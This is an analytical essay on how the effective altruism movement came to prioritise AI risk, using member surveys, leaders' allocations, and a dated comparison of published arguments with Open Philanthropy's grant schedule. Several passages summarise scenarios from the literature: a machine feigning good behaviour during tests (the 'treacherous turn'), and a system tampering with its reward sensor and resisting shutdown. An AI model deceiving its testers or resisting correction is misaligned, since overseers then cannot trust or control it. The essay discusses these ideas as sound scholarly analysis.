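This rests on memory, and people tend to remember their past opinions as more consistent than they were. Like the matched sample, it also leaves out people who had left. A result from 2019 suggests that this omission matters. Among respondents whose interest in effective altruism had fallen over the previous year, a difference in cause preferences was the second most common reason. These respondents were still interested enough to take the survey, and people who had left entirely may well have given the same reason more often.

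### What cohorts and engagement can settle

In the 2017 survey, about half of those who had heard of effective altruism by 2013 rated AI as a top or near-top priority, compared with a smaller share of those who heard of it later. This is what we would expect if longer exposure turns people toward AI.

Hurford and Barnett read this gap, along with the net shift toward AI among people who answered twice, as a sign that more exposure to the movement makes members more likely to support AI safety. But the gap could also reflect who joined when. The early movement drew heavily on LessWrong, the most common way respondents to the 2015 survey had heard of effective altruism, at 20%, and people recruited there may have cared about AI from the beginning. Hurford and Barnett did consider this kind of explanation for support for poverty work, which was lower among newcomers than veterans in 2015 but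 higher in 2017. The kind of person who joined had evidently changed within a couple of years, so simply comparing old and new members can't isolate the effect of time in the movement.

Later surveys asked people how engaged they were, and their answers predicted their priorities better than the number of years since they joined. In 2020, average support for long-term causes rose with each step in engagement, while support for near-term causes fell. The pattern appeared even among people who had joined in the same year, so engaged members do not favour AI merely because they come from an earlier, more AI-minded generation.

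It doesn't show whether engagement leads people to accept the arguments about AI or the reverse. People who attend conferences and read the EA Forum will hear more of those arguments and may come to accept them, but people who already accept them will also find more to do in a movement whose conferences, jobs and advisers are so often concerned with AI. The survey's engagement scale adds to the difficulty because its top level favours people with a role inside the movement. A doctor who gives half her salary to malaria charities could be at least as committed and still choose a 3.

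In the 2020 results, among the most engaged people, those who had been in the movement for several years were noticeably less supportive of near-term causes than recent arrivals. At lower levels of engagement, the number of years made little difference. The gap among the most engaged could have arisen because supporters of near-term causes left or because members were persuaded to change their views, though it would be strange if only the most committed members were leaving for this reason.

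How people came into the movement mattered too. In 2019, LessWrong members had about 2.5 times the odds of others of rating AI the top priority, after allowing for other differences, and people who got involved through 80,000 Hours had about 1.9 times the odds. Those who came through Giving What We Can leaned toward poverty. As 80,000 Hours recruited a larger share of the movement, that alone could have raised AI's rating. But all the characteristics in Rethink Priorities' models for individual causes together explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement about causes was between people with similar recorded characteristics.

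Together, the surveys provide stronger evidence for persuasion than for turnover, partly because they are not well suited to detecting turnover. A proper test would resurvey everyone who took one of the surveys, including those who had since cut ties with the movement.

The headline ratings probably overstate support for AI in the movement at large, because the survey reaches a higher proportion of very engaged people than of casual ones. In 2022 highly engaged respondents gave AI the highest average rating of any cause, while less engaged respondents rated poverty highest. The highly engaged group may be more relevant to the question of who influenced grants and careers, but it doesn't represent the average member.

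### What the leaders wanted

The organisations' leaders went further than their members. At the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting, attendees said how they thought the movement should divide its money and labour. The results were not officially released, but 80,000 Hours published a summary and compared it with Todd's rough estimate of the division at the time.

| Cause | Attendees' ideal | Estimated share then |
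|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% |
| Movement-building, rationality and comparing causes | 23% | 17% |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% |
| Broad work on the long-term future | 9% | 1% |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% |

The remaining causes had a few percent each. Attendees wanted AI's share to more than double and poverty's to fall by more than two-thirds. A similar survey at the 2019 Leaders Forum had much the same results.

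No survey of members in this period asked them to divide up resources, so these figures can't be compared directly with members' views. 80,000 Hours compared the 2019 leaders' answers with Forum readers' top causes in the EA Survey. It found broad agreement that AI should get more, but warned that people's favourite cause doesn't show how they would ideally divide resources. For example, if every member wanted 60% for poverty and 40% for AI, none would name AI as their top cause, yet they would all want a larger share for AI than the leaders did.

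Members gave their own ideal split in a supplementary survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. About 600 people took part, though not all of them answered every question. On average they gave AI 23% and global health 30%. The leaders' 28% for AI isn't directly comparable, because nearly a quarter of their total went to movement-building, which members had no separate option for. Without movement-building, the leaders' ideal becomes about 36% for AI and 12% for poverty. The leaders of 2020 therefore wanted about one and a half times as much for AI as members did three years later, and well under half as much for global health. Highly engaged members leaned only somewhat further toward AI than the rest.

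80,000 Hours had expected a poll of Forum members to look much like the leaders' answers. The later survey drew on a wider group, so it isn't a strict test of that prediction, but its results on global health give the prediction little support.

The results partly reflect who attended. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that having so many longtermist staff at the 2020 meeting may have influenced the results. A commenter on the EA Forum later said that the Leaders Forum had historically not invited people who promoted global health, and that observers then cited the leaders' lack of interest in it as a reason to give it lower priority.

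The average could depend on who was invited. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that staff of longtermist organisations would on average give AI 33% and everyone else would give it 13%. A meeting with three longtermists for every other guest would average 28%, while one with equal numbers would average 23%, even if nobody changed their view. The size of the gap between leaders and members is therefore uncertain, though it is less doubtful that a gap exists. Even the second meeting's average would be far above the 13% that AI was estimated to receive.

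The attendees were a poor sample of effective altruists, but their answers are still relevant because they represented fairly well the people who decided what the longtermist organisations would do next. Their opinions could directly affect hiring, advice and grant applications, whereas an ordinary member who rated poverty first had no say in those decisions.

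## When the arguments for AI risk were written down

The leaders who wanted AI to get 28% of the movement's resources in 2020 could draw on a public literature more than a decade old. Its authors varied greatly in how much they gave an outsider to check. Five tests help to compare them:

- Premises: did the author state the steps separately, so that a reader could reject one and see what followed?
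- Machine learning: did the author connect the danger to systems that learn from data or rewards?
- Probabilities: did the author put a number on the chance of catastrophe? Odds or dates for the arrival of advanced AI count as a partial answer.
- Objections: did the author answer specific objections?
- Review: did anyone else publish a detailed response within about two years?

These tests measure how easily someone outside the movement could have found a mistake, so an author can fail several of them and still be right.

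### Before the grants began

In 2008 Yudkowsky set out an early version of the classic arguments in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom co-edited. Most of the chapter concerned intelligence in general, but Yudkowsky also retold a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that was trained to find tanks in photographs. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead.

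Later that year Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that competing firms would trade and copy, so that no project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let one system overtake all the others. Neither persuaded the other, but they traced their dispute to a specific disagreement about how many separate ideas intelligence requires. Karnofsky was still working on that question in 2016.

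The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises in 2010. He reasoned that if people build AI as capable as themselves, it can design a better AI, which can design a still better one, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision stops the process. He cautiously forecast that this would happen within centuries. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a double issue to responses, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. Few later authors received such a thorough response. But his premises concerned whether superhuman machines would arrive, and he treated the danger from them as a further question.

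Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July 2014. Danaher considered it the most comprehensive treatment so far in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), and reduced its case to three premises: the first superintelligent machine could gain a decisive advantage, it could have almost any goal, and it would probably seek resources that people depend on. The first two premises are about what could happen, and Bostrom didn't attach odds to them, so a reader who accepted all three would still not know whether to put the danger at 1% or 50%.

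### Two critics in 2015

Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, examined one obvious reply to Bostrom, which was that engineers could test a new machine repeatedly in a sealed, simulated environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom's answer was the "treacherous turn": a clever machine with bad goals would behave well during the tests so that it would be released.

Danaher compared this to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some believers say that people can't conclude suffering is pointless just because it looks pointless, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. In both cases the defender rejects an inference from how things seem to how they are. Danaher thought this could be a problem for Bostrom. If good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, then either Bostrom's position is absurd or the situation is even more alarming than he suggested.

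A less absolute version of the treacherous turn avoids this dilemma. As an invented example, suppose half of all advanced machines would be dangerous, and that all of the safe ones and 90% of the dangerous ones pass the tests. Passing then lowers the chance that a machine is dangerous from 50% to about 47%, which is weak evidence of safety. Danaher allowed that Bostrom might accept something like this, but found it hard to tell from the book. He presented his criticism as a way to strengthen the argument, and accepted that legitimate concerns about AI could survive it.

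In August 2015 Dylan Matthews, a journalist who often wrote about effective altruism, published an article in Vox about the EA Global conference he had just attended. His complaints covered both AI and the movement's lack of diversity. He suspected that computer scientists had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science, and he thought their research might hasten the disaster they feared. People at the conference had also told him that the work was worthwhile however small its chance of success. Matthews recognised this as "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a promise is worth acting on, however unlikely, if the reward is large enough. He doubted that anyone could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰.

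A reply on the EA Forum soon pointed out that Yudkowsky had introduced Pascal's mugging as an unsolved problem, not as advice, and that the case for AI safety didn't need such tiny probabilities. A volunteer in a US presidential campaign might have a chance of between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 of changing the result, and hardly anyone thinks that makes volunteering irrational. The case also didn't require future people to count as much as present ones. If each of the next twelve generations mattered a tenth as much as the present one, together they would matter slightly more than it does.

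The reply was less convincing about the odds. Its author suggested that someone uncertain about Matthews's doubts should put the probabilities closer to 50%. But AI safety work helps only if several uncertain things are all true, and if three independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. That is still far larger than 10⁻¹⁵, so the reply answered Matthews's most extreme claim. Neither piece estimated how much one more grant would change the outcome, which a donor would also want to know.

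### Open Philanthropy's first account

In the same month, Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker, explained its reasoning at length in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Staff called this a "shallow investigation", meaning a brief look to help them decide what to research further. The original copy, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, warned that staff had not checked it as closely as they would a standard recommendation.

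The staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011, and in 2014 they published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists. At first they mainly wanted to know why mainstream researchers had ignored the arguments. They paused the investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference, and resumed it after attending.

Open Philanthropy's staff described two main dangers. People might lose control of an advanced system, or governments or other groups might use AI for war or social control. Staff relied heavily on Bostrom for the first. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised them, suggested that a country might, for example, automate its military strategy, and that rivals who saw this coming might no longer trust nuclear deterrence. Staff thought such risks might matter as much as loss of control, although MIRI and Bostrom's institute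 had paid them less attention.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for taking loss of control seriously:

- Humans dominate other species, probably because of their intelligence, and often harm them through competition for resources without any malice.
- Human intelligence evolved quickly from that of our ancestors. The difference may be small on an absolute scale, yet its effects were enormous.
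- Engineers can show that a bridge is safe under a limited range of conditions, but nobody knows how to do this for a capable system that acts in a wide variety of situations.
- Researchers had made much more progress in getting machines to acquire knowledge than in getting them to acquire suitable goals.

An outsider could consider each of these separately and follow the argument, but could not check how much support it had. Staff admitted in footnotes that they had not documented the factual claims behind the first two. For the fourth, and for their belief that there was no clear way to avoid such problems, they wrote that their reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations.

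Staff openly acknowledged ways it might be wrong. Narrower systems might change the world before general ones arrived, and advisory tools might come before machines that act for themselves. A machine with a faulty goal might do nothing but tamper with its own reward signal. Progress might also be slow around the human level, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

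They had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks and took *The Myth of AI*, an Edge.org discussion of *Superintelligence*, as broadly representative. They found most of it unconvincing because many contributors attacked the idea of resentful, conscious machines, whereas Bostrom worried about machines that pursue a badly stated goal too well. For detailed replies, they referred readers to a collection by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who by then worked at GiveWell. They agreed with much of it but had not examined it closely.

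The staff's treatment of an open letter on AI research, signed by many prominent scientists, is harder to accept. Staff saw reason to take loss of control more seriously if the signatories had meant to support work on it, but also reason for concern if they had signed without considering it, since the people best placed to examine the problem were not doing so. Such neglect is a good reason for a donor to step in, but it isn't evidence that machines are dangerous, because one would expect it whether the risk were large or negligible.

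Open Philanthropy gave no probability of its own for catastrophe. Its staff cited a survey in which many researchers put the chance of human-level machines within ten years at 10%, but the staff had not vetted those judgements. They also worried that early work might prove redundant if others did the important research once the danger was closer. They still favoured preparing because the risks were plausible, the possible losses were extreme, and very few people with machine-learning expertise were working on the problem.

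### The forecast of 2016

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. It gave its reasons in two posts. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), introduced the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system could lack many human abilities. For example, it might only greatly speed up scientific research.

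Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought a much more thorough investigation would probably support this figure, and he was highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

Karnofsky began with surveys. In the best one available, the median date researchers gave for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the average was 2034. But only 29 of the 100 researchers approached had responded, as Wiblin noted when he used the same survey. Karnofsky gave it little weight because he suspected that most answers were off the cuff and that people willing to answer might be unusually enthusiastic.

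He relied mainly on Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career machine-learning researchers whom he described as close friends. They returned to the question that had divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was whether each human skill needs its own specialised algorithm or a few general methods cover most of them. Transformative AI is probably far off if each skill needs its own algorithm, but it could come much sooner if a few methods are enough. Deep learning had made it more credible that a few would be enough. In one image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person.

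The advisers and three other researchers were writing a list of the major unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky reported that the list was not clearly very long and that nothing on it plainly required decades of trial and error. Together, the advisers' own estimates implied at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

The list was not public. Karnofsky said readers could check his account of the surveys on their own and confirm the general points about AI and neuroscience by talking to experts. But he didn't expect them to reach his view of the unsolved problems unless they became experts or came to trust technical advisers as he had. He also said the surveys and trends alone would not justify his conclusion.

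This gap mattered because the forecast affected how much priority AI received. Karnofsky wrote that without it, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the cause deserved some money, but not whether it deserved as much attention as the staff were about to give it.

### The philanthropic opportunity

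The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has the same main title as the 2015 overview. In it, Karnofsky argued that the cause was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He called it a larger bet than any other focus area that year, mainly in senior staff time, because he wasn't sure that staff would find large grants to make.

He expected progress in AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, since people would take precautions. His case depended on how much was at stake. Even after discounting for a 10% chance that the issue would matter within 20 years, he thought it more important than anything Open Philanthropy had considered in US policy.

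His main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had once thought that the methods used to build transformative AI would differ so much from current ones that present research would be irrelevant. He had less reason to worry about this if the technology might arrive within 20 years, and conversations with researchers had convinced him that they already had real problems to work on.

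One of Karnofsky's examples started from DeepMind's Atari program, which learned to play games by maximising its score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might get the highest reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward, then preventing anyone from turning the system off or restoring the sensor. If it discovered this strategy only after leaving the laboratory, it could pass its tests and become dangerous later. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it starts from a standard machine-learning method and does not require a machine that plans to deceive its testers.

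Open Philanthropy had also sought out critics. Staff asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post, about three-quarters of them with senior researchers. They met only a couple of strong sceptics. Most of the others seemed generally supportive, but most had spent little time on the subject, so their support is weak evidence.

The missing conversations weaken this evidence further. Karnofsky noted that a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical had declined to talk. If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics were 2 of the 25 who talked, or 8%. If the ten who had not yet talked were all strong sceptics, the share would be 12 of 35, or 34%. The notes stayed private, so readers couldn't judge the quality of the objections.

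Karnofsky listed further reservations. His advisers and the effective altruism community might form an echo chamber, well-funded laboratories might solve the problems without philanthropic help, and preventing serious accidents might turn out to be easy. He also feared that publicity could provoke premature regulation. The post doesn't settle these points, but it already included most of the objections a critic of the decision would have raised.

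A year later, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, gave an update in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He restated the forecast as more than 10% by 2036, so that the date would not keep moving back. Technical safety research now looked somewhat more tractable to him, because it had been easier to interest academics than he expected. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, and admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't know where to find people with the right skills.

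### Technical problems and career advice

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, and Karnofsky added a link to it within days. Three of its six authors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, were his advisers, so readers could now see some of their technical thinking. The paper set out five research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish sooner. It made the subject respectable in machine learning partly by leaving out the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. It supported Karnofsky's claim that there was useful work to do, but it contained no forecast, so it didn't support his estimate of how soon people would need that work.

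80,000 Hours had published its own profile in April, telling readers that the main opportunity was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep a machine's goals in line with human intentions. The expanded 2017 version gave a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe, unlike the Open Philanthropy accounts.

Wiblin described deep learning accurately in that version but illustrated the danger with an older kind of story. A drug company's algorithms become so good at designing compounds that people stop supervising them, and only then does someone tell them to reduce cancer. They invent a drug that prevents cancer by killing all its users years later, before they can develop the disease. Garfinkel objected in 2018 to this order of events, in which a system becomes highly capable before it is given its goal. A machine-learning researcher could reasonably have found the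 example odd.

80,000 Hours did not publish what it called its longest and most in-depth profile of AI risk, written by Hilton, until August 2022.

### The later arguments

In February 2018 two authors challenged the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano argued that weaker systems would probably transform the economy before the most powerful ones existed, so the world would have some warning. Katja Grace of AI Impacts went through the arguments for a large jump one at a time and found none convincing enough to make her expect one. Neither concluded that AI was safe, and Christiano thought the gradual change he expected could still happen within a few years and go badly.

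Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) traced the problem to the standard practice of giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. He also devoted a chapter to objections, which made the book a useful introduction for people who had dismissed Bostrom.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (March 2020) added an explicit estimate, a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. In September 2020, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* rebuilt the argument around systems that acquire their goals through training, without assuming a sudden leap in capabilities. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy and released in draft in April 2021, split the case into six premises and gave each a probability. Multiplying them gave about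 a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Date | Text | Premises | Machine learning | Probabilities | Objections | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| 2008 | Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
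| Aug. 2015 | Open Philanthropy's overview | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| April 2016, expanded 2017 | 80,000 Hours' profile | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky's two posts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Feb. 2018 | Christiano and Grace on sudden jumps | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
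| Oct. 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice* | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Sept. 2020 | Ngo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are judgements and depend heavily on how strict the coder is. Carlsmith is the first to earn a clear yes on every test, helped by the detailed reviews he published in December 2021. A coder who counted "partly" as a pass would choose *Superintelligence*, which came out nearly seven years before Carlsmith's report. Bostrom discussed reinforcement learning and reported forecasts, but he didn't put much emphasis on either.

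The accounts that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours published between 2015 and 2017 meet every part of the lenient standard except review. Nobody seems to have written a detailed public response to any of them at the time, partly because they were organisations' explanations of their own decisions, and academics rarely review blog posts by grantmakers.

### How scarce was the criticism?

Detailed criticism of the general case did exist before the movement's commitment grew.

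| Date | Critic | Main objection | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson | Progress spreads too widely for one system to leap ahead | Yudkowsky, in the debate |
| 2012 | Respondents to Chalmers | Various, covering most of his argument | Chalmers, the same year |
| 2012 | Karnofsky, before he changed his mind | People could build tools that advise instead of agents that act | Yudkowsky, within weeks |
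| 2014 | Contributors to *The Myth of AI* | Fears of hostile machines are fanciful | Muehlhauser's collection, 2015 |
| 2015 | Danaher | Bostrom leaves no test that could show a machine is safe | None widely known |
| 2015 | Matthews | The case is self-serving and relies on tiny probabilities | The EA Forum reply |
| 2018 | Christiano and Grace | The arguments for a sudden leap are weak | Discussion on blogs and forums |

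The list is incomplete, but it refutes the claim that nobody had examined the arguments. The narrower complaint, that few machine-learning experts had examined them in detail, is better supported. Hanson was an economist, Karnofsky a grantmaker, Danaher a lawyer and Matthews a journalist. Danaher named Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore as probably the leading academic critics. Both worked on AI, but they were well outside the mainstream of the field.

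Wei Dai was right that LessWrong users had noticed many of the flaws in the classic arguments early on. But he was pessimistic about AI, and objected that those arguments left out most of his reasons. A grantmaker who read him might have funded different research, but would have had no obvious reason to spend less.

Publication dates can also make changes of opinion look later than they were. A commenter in Garfinkel's Forum thread recalled that by summer 2017, staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Christiano's post on sudden jumps came out at least half a year later. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s, since it depended little on new evidence.

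Garfinkel recalled people seriously wondering whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long, because human-level AI might arrive first. The commenter recalled only a joke that there would be time to finish one, though another participant's experience was closer to Garfinkel's. The commenter did remember people in 2016 poring over second-hand remarks from supposed authorities, which nobody could rebut in writing. One was a rumour that unnamed staff at OpenAI expected AI very soon.

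Critics also had little reason to write for this audience. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, someone with a doctorate in semiconductors and a machine-learning job at Netflix offered to help as a sceptic. A member replied that he wanted a serious critic to, among other things, know *Superintelligence* well and be willing to defend or revise the criticism after others had responded. These conditions were reasonable, but meeting them would take an outsider a lot of unpaid work on an argument he thought was probably wrong. Another commenter, who sometimes wrote sceptically about AI catastrophe, was frustrated by how hard it was to get replies.

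## Putting the dates side by side: did commitment come before justification?

A reader can use a published argument to question a grant in advance only if the argument comes out before the money does. For each text, we can therefore ask how much of the period's AI money had already gone out when it appeared. For a text published on date d, let

C(d) = AI dollars awarded from January 2015 up to d ÷ AI dollars awarded from January 2015 to December 2021

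If C(d) is near 0%, almost all the money came after the text, while a figure near 100% means the text came too late to help anyone check the grants beforehand. C(d) describes only the order of events, so a low figure doesn't show that the text persuaded funders.

### Calculating C(d)

The main calculation uses Open Philanthropy's grants, which make up nearly 80% of the money we can date. The yearly totals are estimates reconstructed from the regression in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* and add up to about $216 million in 2020 dollars.

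For a text published partway through a year, C(d) is a range. Karnofsky published his two posts in May 2016. Open Philanthropy awarded about $1.3 million in 2015 and about $10 million in 2016. C(d) for the posts is therefore between 0.6% (1.3 ÷ 216), if none of the 2016 money had been awarded by May, and 5.2% (11.3 ÷ 216), if all of it had. The true figure must be below 5.2%, because the grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI came in August.

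Known awards narrow some of the other ranges. Open Philanthropy had awarded about $136 million by the end of 2020, and CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, so at least $144 million had been awarded when Carlsmith released his draft in April 2021. At least $39 million was still to come, which CSET received in August.

| Date | Text | Awarded by then ($m) | C(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | 0 | 0% |
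| Aug. 2015 | Open Philanthropy's overview | at most 1.3 | under 1% |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky's two posts | 1.3 to 11 | 1% to 5% |
| Feb. 2018 | Christiano and Grace on sudden jumps | 53 to 60 | 25% to 28% |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice* | 126 to 136 | 58% to 63% |
| Sept. 2020 | Ngo | 126 to 136 | 58% to 63% |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | 144 to 177 | 67% to 82% |

*Historical EA funding data* dates Open Philanthropy's first long-term grant to 2015, so the zero for 2014 is secure. The figure for May 2016 depends on how the reconstruction divides about $30 million among 2016, 2018 and 2020. Known awards account for nearly $13 million of that in 2018 and 2020, so even the most unfavourable division would leave C(d) below 9%.

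The dates are precise only to the month. For example, Good Ventures records a $78,000 grant for Stanford's AI Index in September 2021 without giving a day. We therefore can't tell which came first when a grant and a text date from the same month, but none of the large awards is close enough to a text for this to matter.

### Career advice and members' opinions

The table below puts the career ranking and the survey results on the same timeline. Its second column gives the share of the period's AI money that Open Philanthropy had awarded by the end of each year.

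| Year | Money awarded by year's end | 80,000 Hours | EA Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0% | Writes about pandemics | Different question |
| 2015 | 1% | – | At most 9.4% put AI first |
| 2016 | 5% | Ranks AI first | No survey |
| 2017 | 25% | AI still first | 16% put AI first |
| 2018 | 28% | AI still first | 23% of men and 9% of women put AI first |
| 2019 | 57% | AI still first | AI third among top priorities |
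| 2020 | 63% | AI still first | AI's average rating still below poverty's |
| 2021 | 100% | AI still first | No survey |

80,000 Hours moved first, ranking AI at the top of its list when Open Philanthropy had awarded at most about a twentieth of the money it would award over the period. Better arguments came out later, but they could not raise the ranking because AI was already at the top.

Members moved more slowly. The clearest measured change in their views, among those who answered both surveys, came between 2015 and 2017. By then they could read *Superintelligence* and the 2016 posts, but not Ngo's or Carlsmith's arguments.

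Support had risen again by the 2024 survey, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022. The *Timeline of AI safety* starts a new period with that release, when AI became a matter of wide public concern. The rise therefore can't be credited to the 2020 and 2021 texts, since members may have rated AI higher without reading Carlsmith's report.

### Three standards of justification

Whether commitment came first depends on what counts as a justification. Three standards seem reasonable enough to test.

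If **any book-length argument** counts as justification, *Superintelligence* qualifies. It came out before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, 80,000 Hours' ranking and the first comparable survey, so C(d) is 0% and the charge is false.

We can't learn what a funder believed from a book, though. In its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy called *Superintelligence* the most detailed argument for one particular risk and added that its staff did not endorse everything in the book. An outsider who refuted a chapter would not have known whether any grant depended on that chapter.

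In May 2016, when C(d) was between 1% and 5%, Open Philanthropy published its own reasons for making AI a priority. At least 95% of the money came later, so the charge that commitment came before justification again fails for the cause as a whole. The charge is nearly as weak against 80,000 Hours, which published its first profile and its method in the same year as the ranking, but its fuller case only in 2017.

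Open Philanthropy kept relying on the 2016 account. The standing page about AI risk on its website referred readers to the second of Karnofsky's posts to explain why the cause was important. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy published around the end of 2020, did the same. By then, about 63% of the money had gone out.

Policy grants are a partial exception. The 2020 post was Open Philanthropy's first to set out its priorities in AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. It listed 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, and Open Philanthropy judged 22 of them to be more than 90% about governance. One of the 22 was the $55 million grant to CSET in 2019. CSET therefore received a little over half of its roughly $102 million in this period before Open Philanthropy had explained its general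 approach to policy.

The explanation was also tentative. Staff wrote that they often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would make things better or worse. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. They illustrated the effect of this uncertainty with a grant that has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise no effect, which is worth 40 units on average. Adding a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm lowers the average to 20. They had no concrete list of goals they were confident about, because their expectations were still changing.

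One question Open Philanthropy listed for further research in 2015 was what policy work could do about the misuse of AI. The question was still largely open when CSET got its first grant. But a research centre is a sensible thing to fund when nobody knows which policies would help, and each of the 37 grants had a page giving its rationale. An outsider could read why staff had made a grant, though they would have found it hard to say which policy results would count as success.

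If the standard is **a premise-by-premise case that fits machine learning and that an outsider can check**, the charge that commitment came before justification is true. Ngo's text of September 2020 is the earliest plausible candidate among the later works, and Carlsmith's draft of April 2021 is the earliest that also gives each premise a probability. C(d) was between 58% and 63% at Ngo's date and between 67% and 82% at Carlsmith's. The career ranking was more than four years old when Ngo published.

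Open Philanthropy had arguably met all but the last few words of the standard in 2016, when at least 95% of the money was still to come. Karnofsky's posts separated their premises and discussed systems that learn from rewards. But they gave no probability of catastrophe, and AI's high priority depended on Karnofsky's forecast. Readers could not check that forecast, so they could not tell whether the case was sound.

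### Which standard the charge needs

The book-length standard is too easy to meet, because a book's length is no evidence that its argument is good. Garfinkel knew *Superintelligence* well, and he complained that people had relied on it without testing it.

Funders also couldn't reasonably have demanded a report like Carlsmith's before funding any AI safety work. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, so a funder that insisted on reading it first might have waited indefinitely.

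The charge makes most sense as a claim about proportion. A funder needs only a plausible reason to start exploring a new field, but as its grants grow, the reasons it gives outsiders should improve. The grants of 2015 and 2016 are easy to defend on that basis. They came to about $11 million, and Open Philanthropy had published an overview of the cause and then two long posts, with a list of the main objections. The $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and the $55 million for CSET in 2019 are harder to defend. Together they make up 39% of the total, and both came between the 2016 posts and the 2020 texts. The commitment had grown several times over, yet in 2020 Open Philanthropy was still referring readers to the 2016 posts for its basic reasons.

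Who bears the risk also matters. Moskovitz and Tuna were giving away their own money and could reasonably act on the judgement of advisers they trusted. A student who gives up biology for AI because of a ranking is risking years of her career on the judgement of advisers she doesn't know, so she needs reasons she can examine herself. 80,000 Hours published scores that she could recalculate, but it later said that such calculations had not been the main basis for its views. The strict standard therefore seems fairer for career advice than for grants, and the movement fell furthest short of it in its career advice.

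### Other ways of counting

The next table repeats the calculation with different treatments of the large grants. For simplicity, it counts only money from calendar years before the year the text came out, so some figures are slightly lower than those above.

| Treatment of grants | May 2016 | Feb. 2018 | March 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in its award year | 1% | 25% | 57% | 63% |
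| Three large awards spread over several years | 1% | 18% | 43% | 56% |
| Whole grants, without OpenAI and CSET | 2% | 28% | 47% | 61% |

For this question, it is better to count money from the date it was awarded, because once Open Philanthropy had promised CSET several years of support, a critic writing in the second year was too late to influence the decision. Spreading the awards over the years they cover makes the charge somewhat weaker, because much of CSET's money then falls after *The Precipice*. It also leaves out money due after 2021.

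Without OpenAI and CSET, the smaller grants that remain follow much the same schedule. The two organizations received most of the money, but some of it came early and some late.

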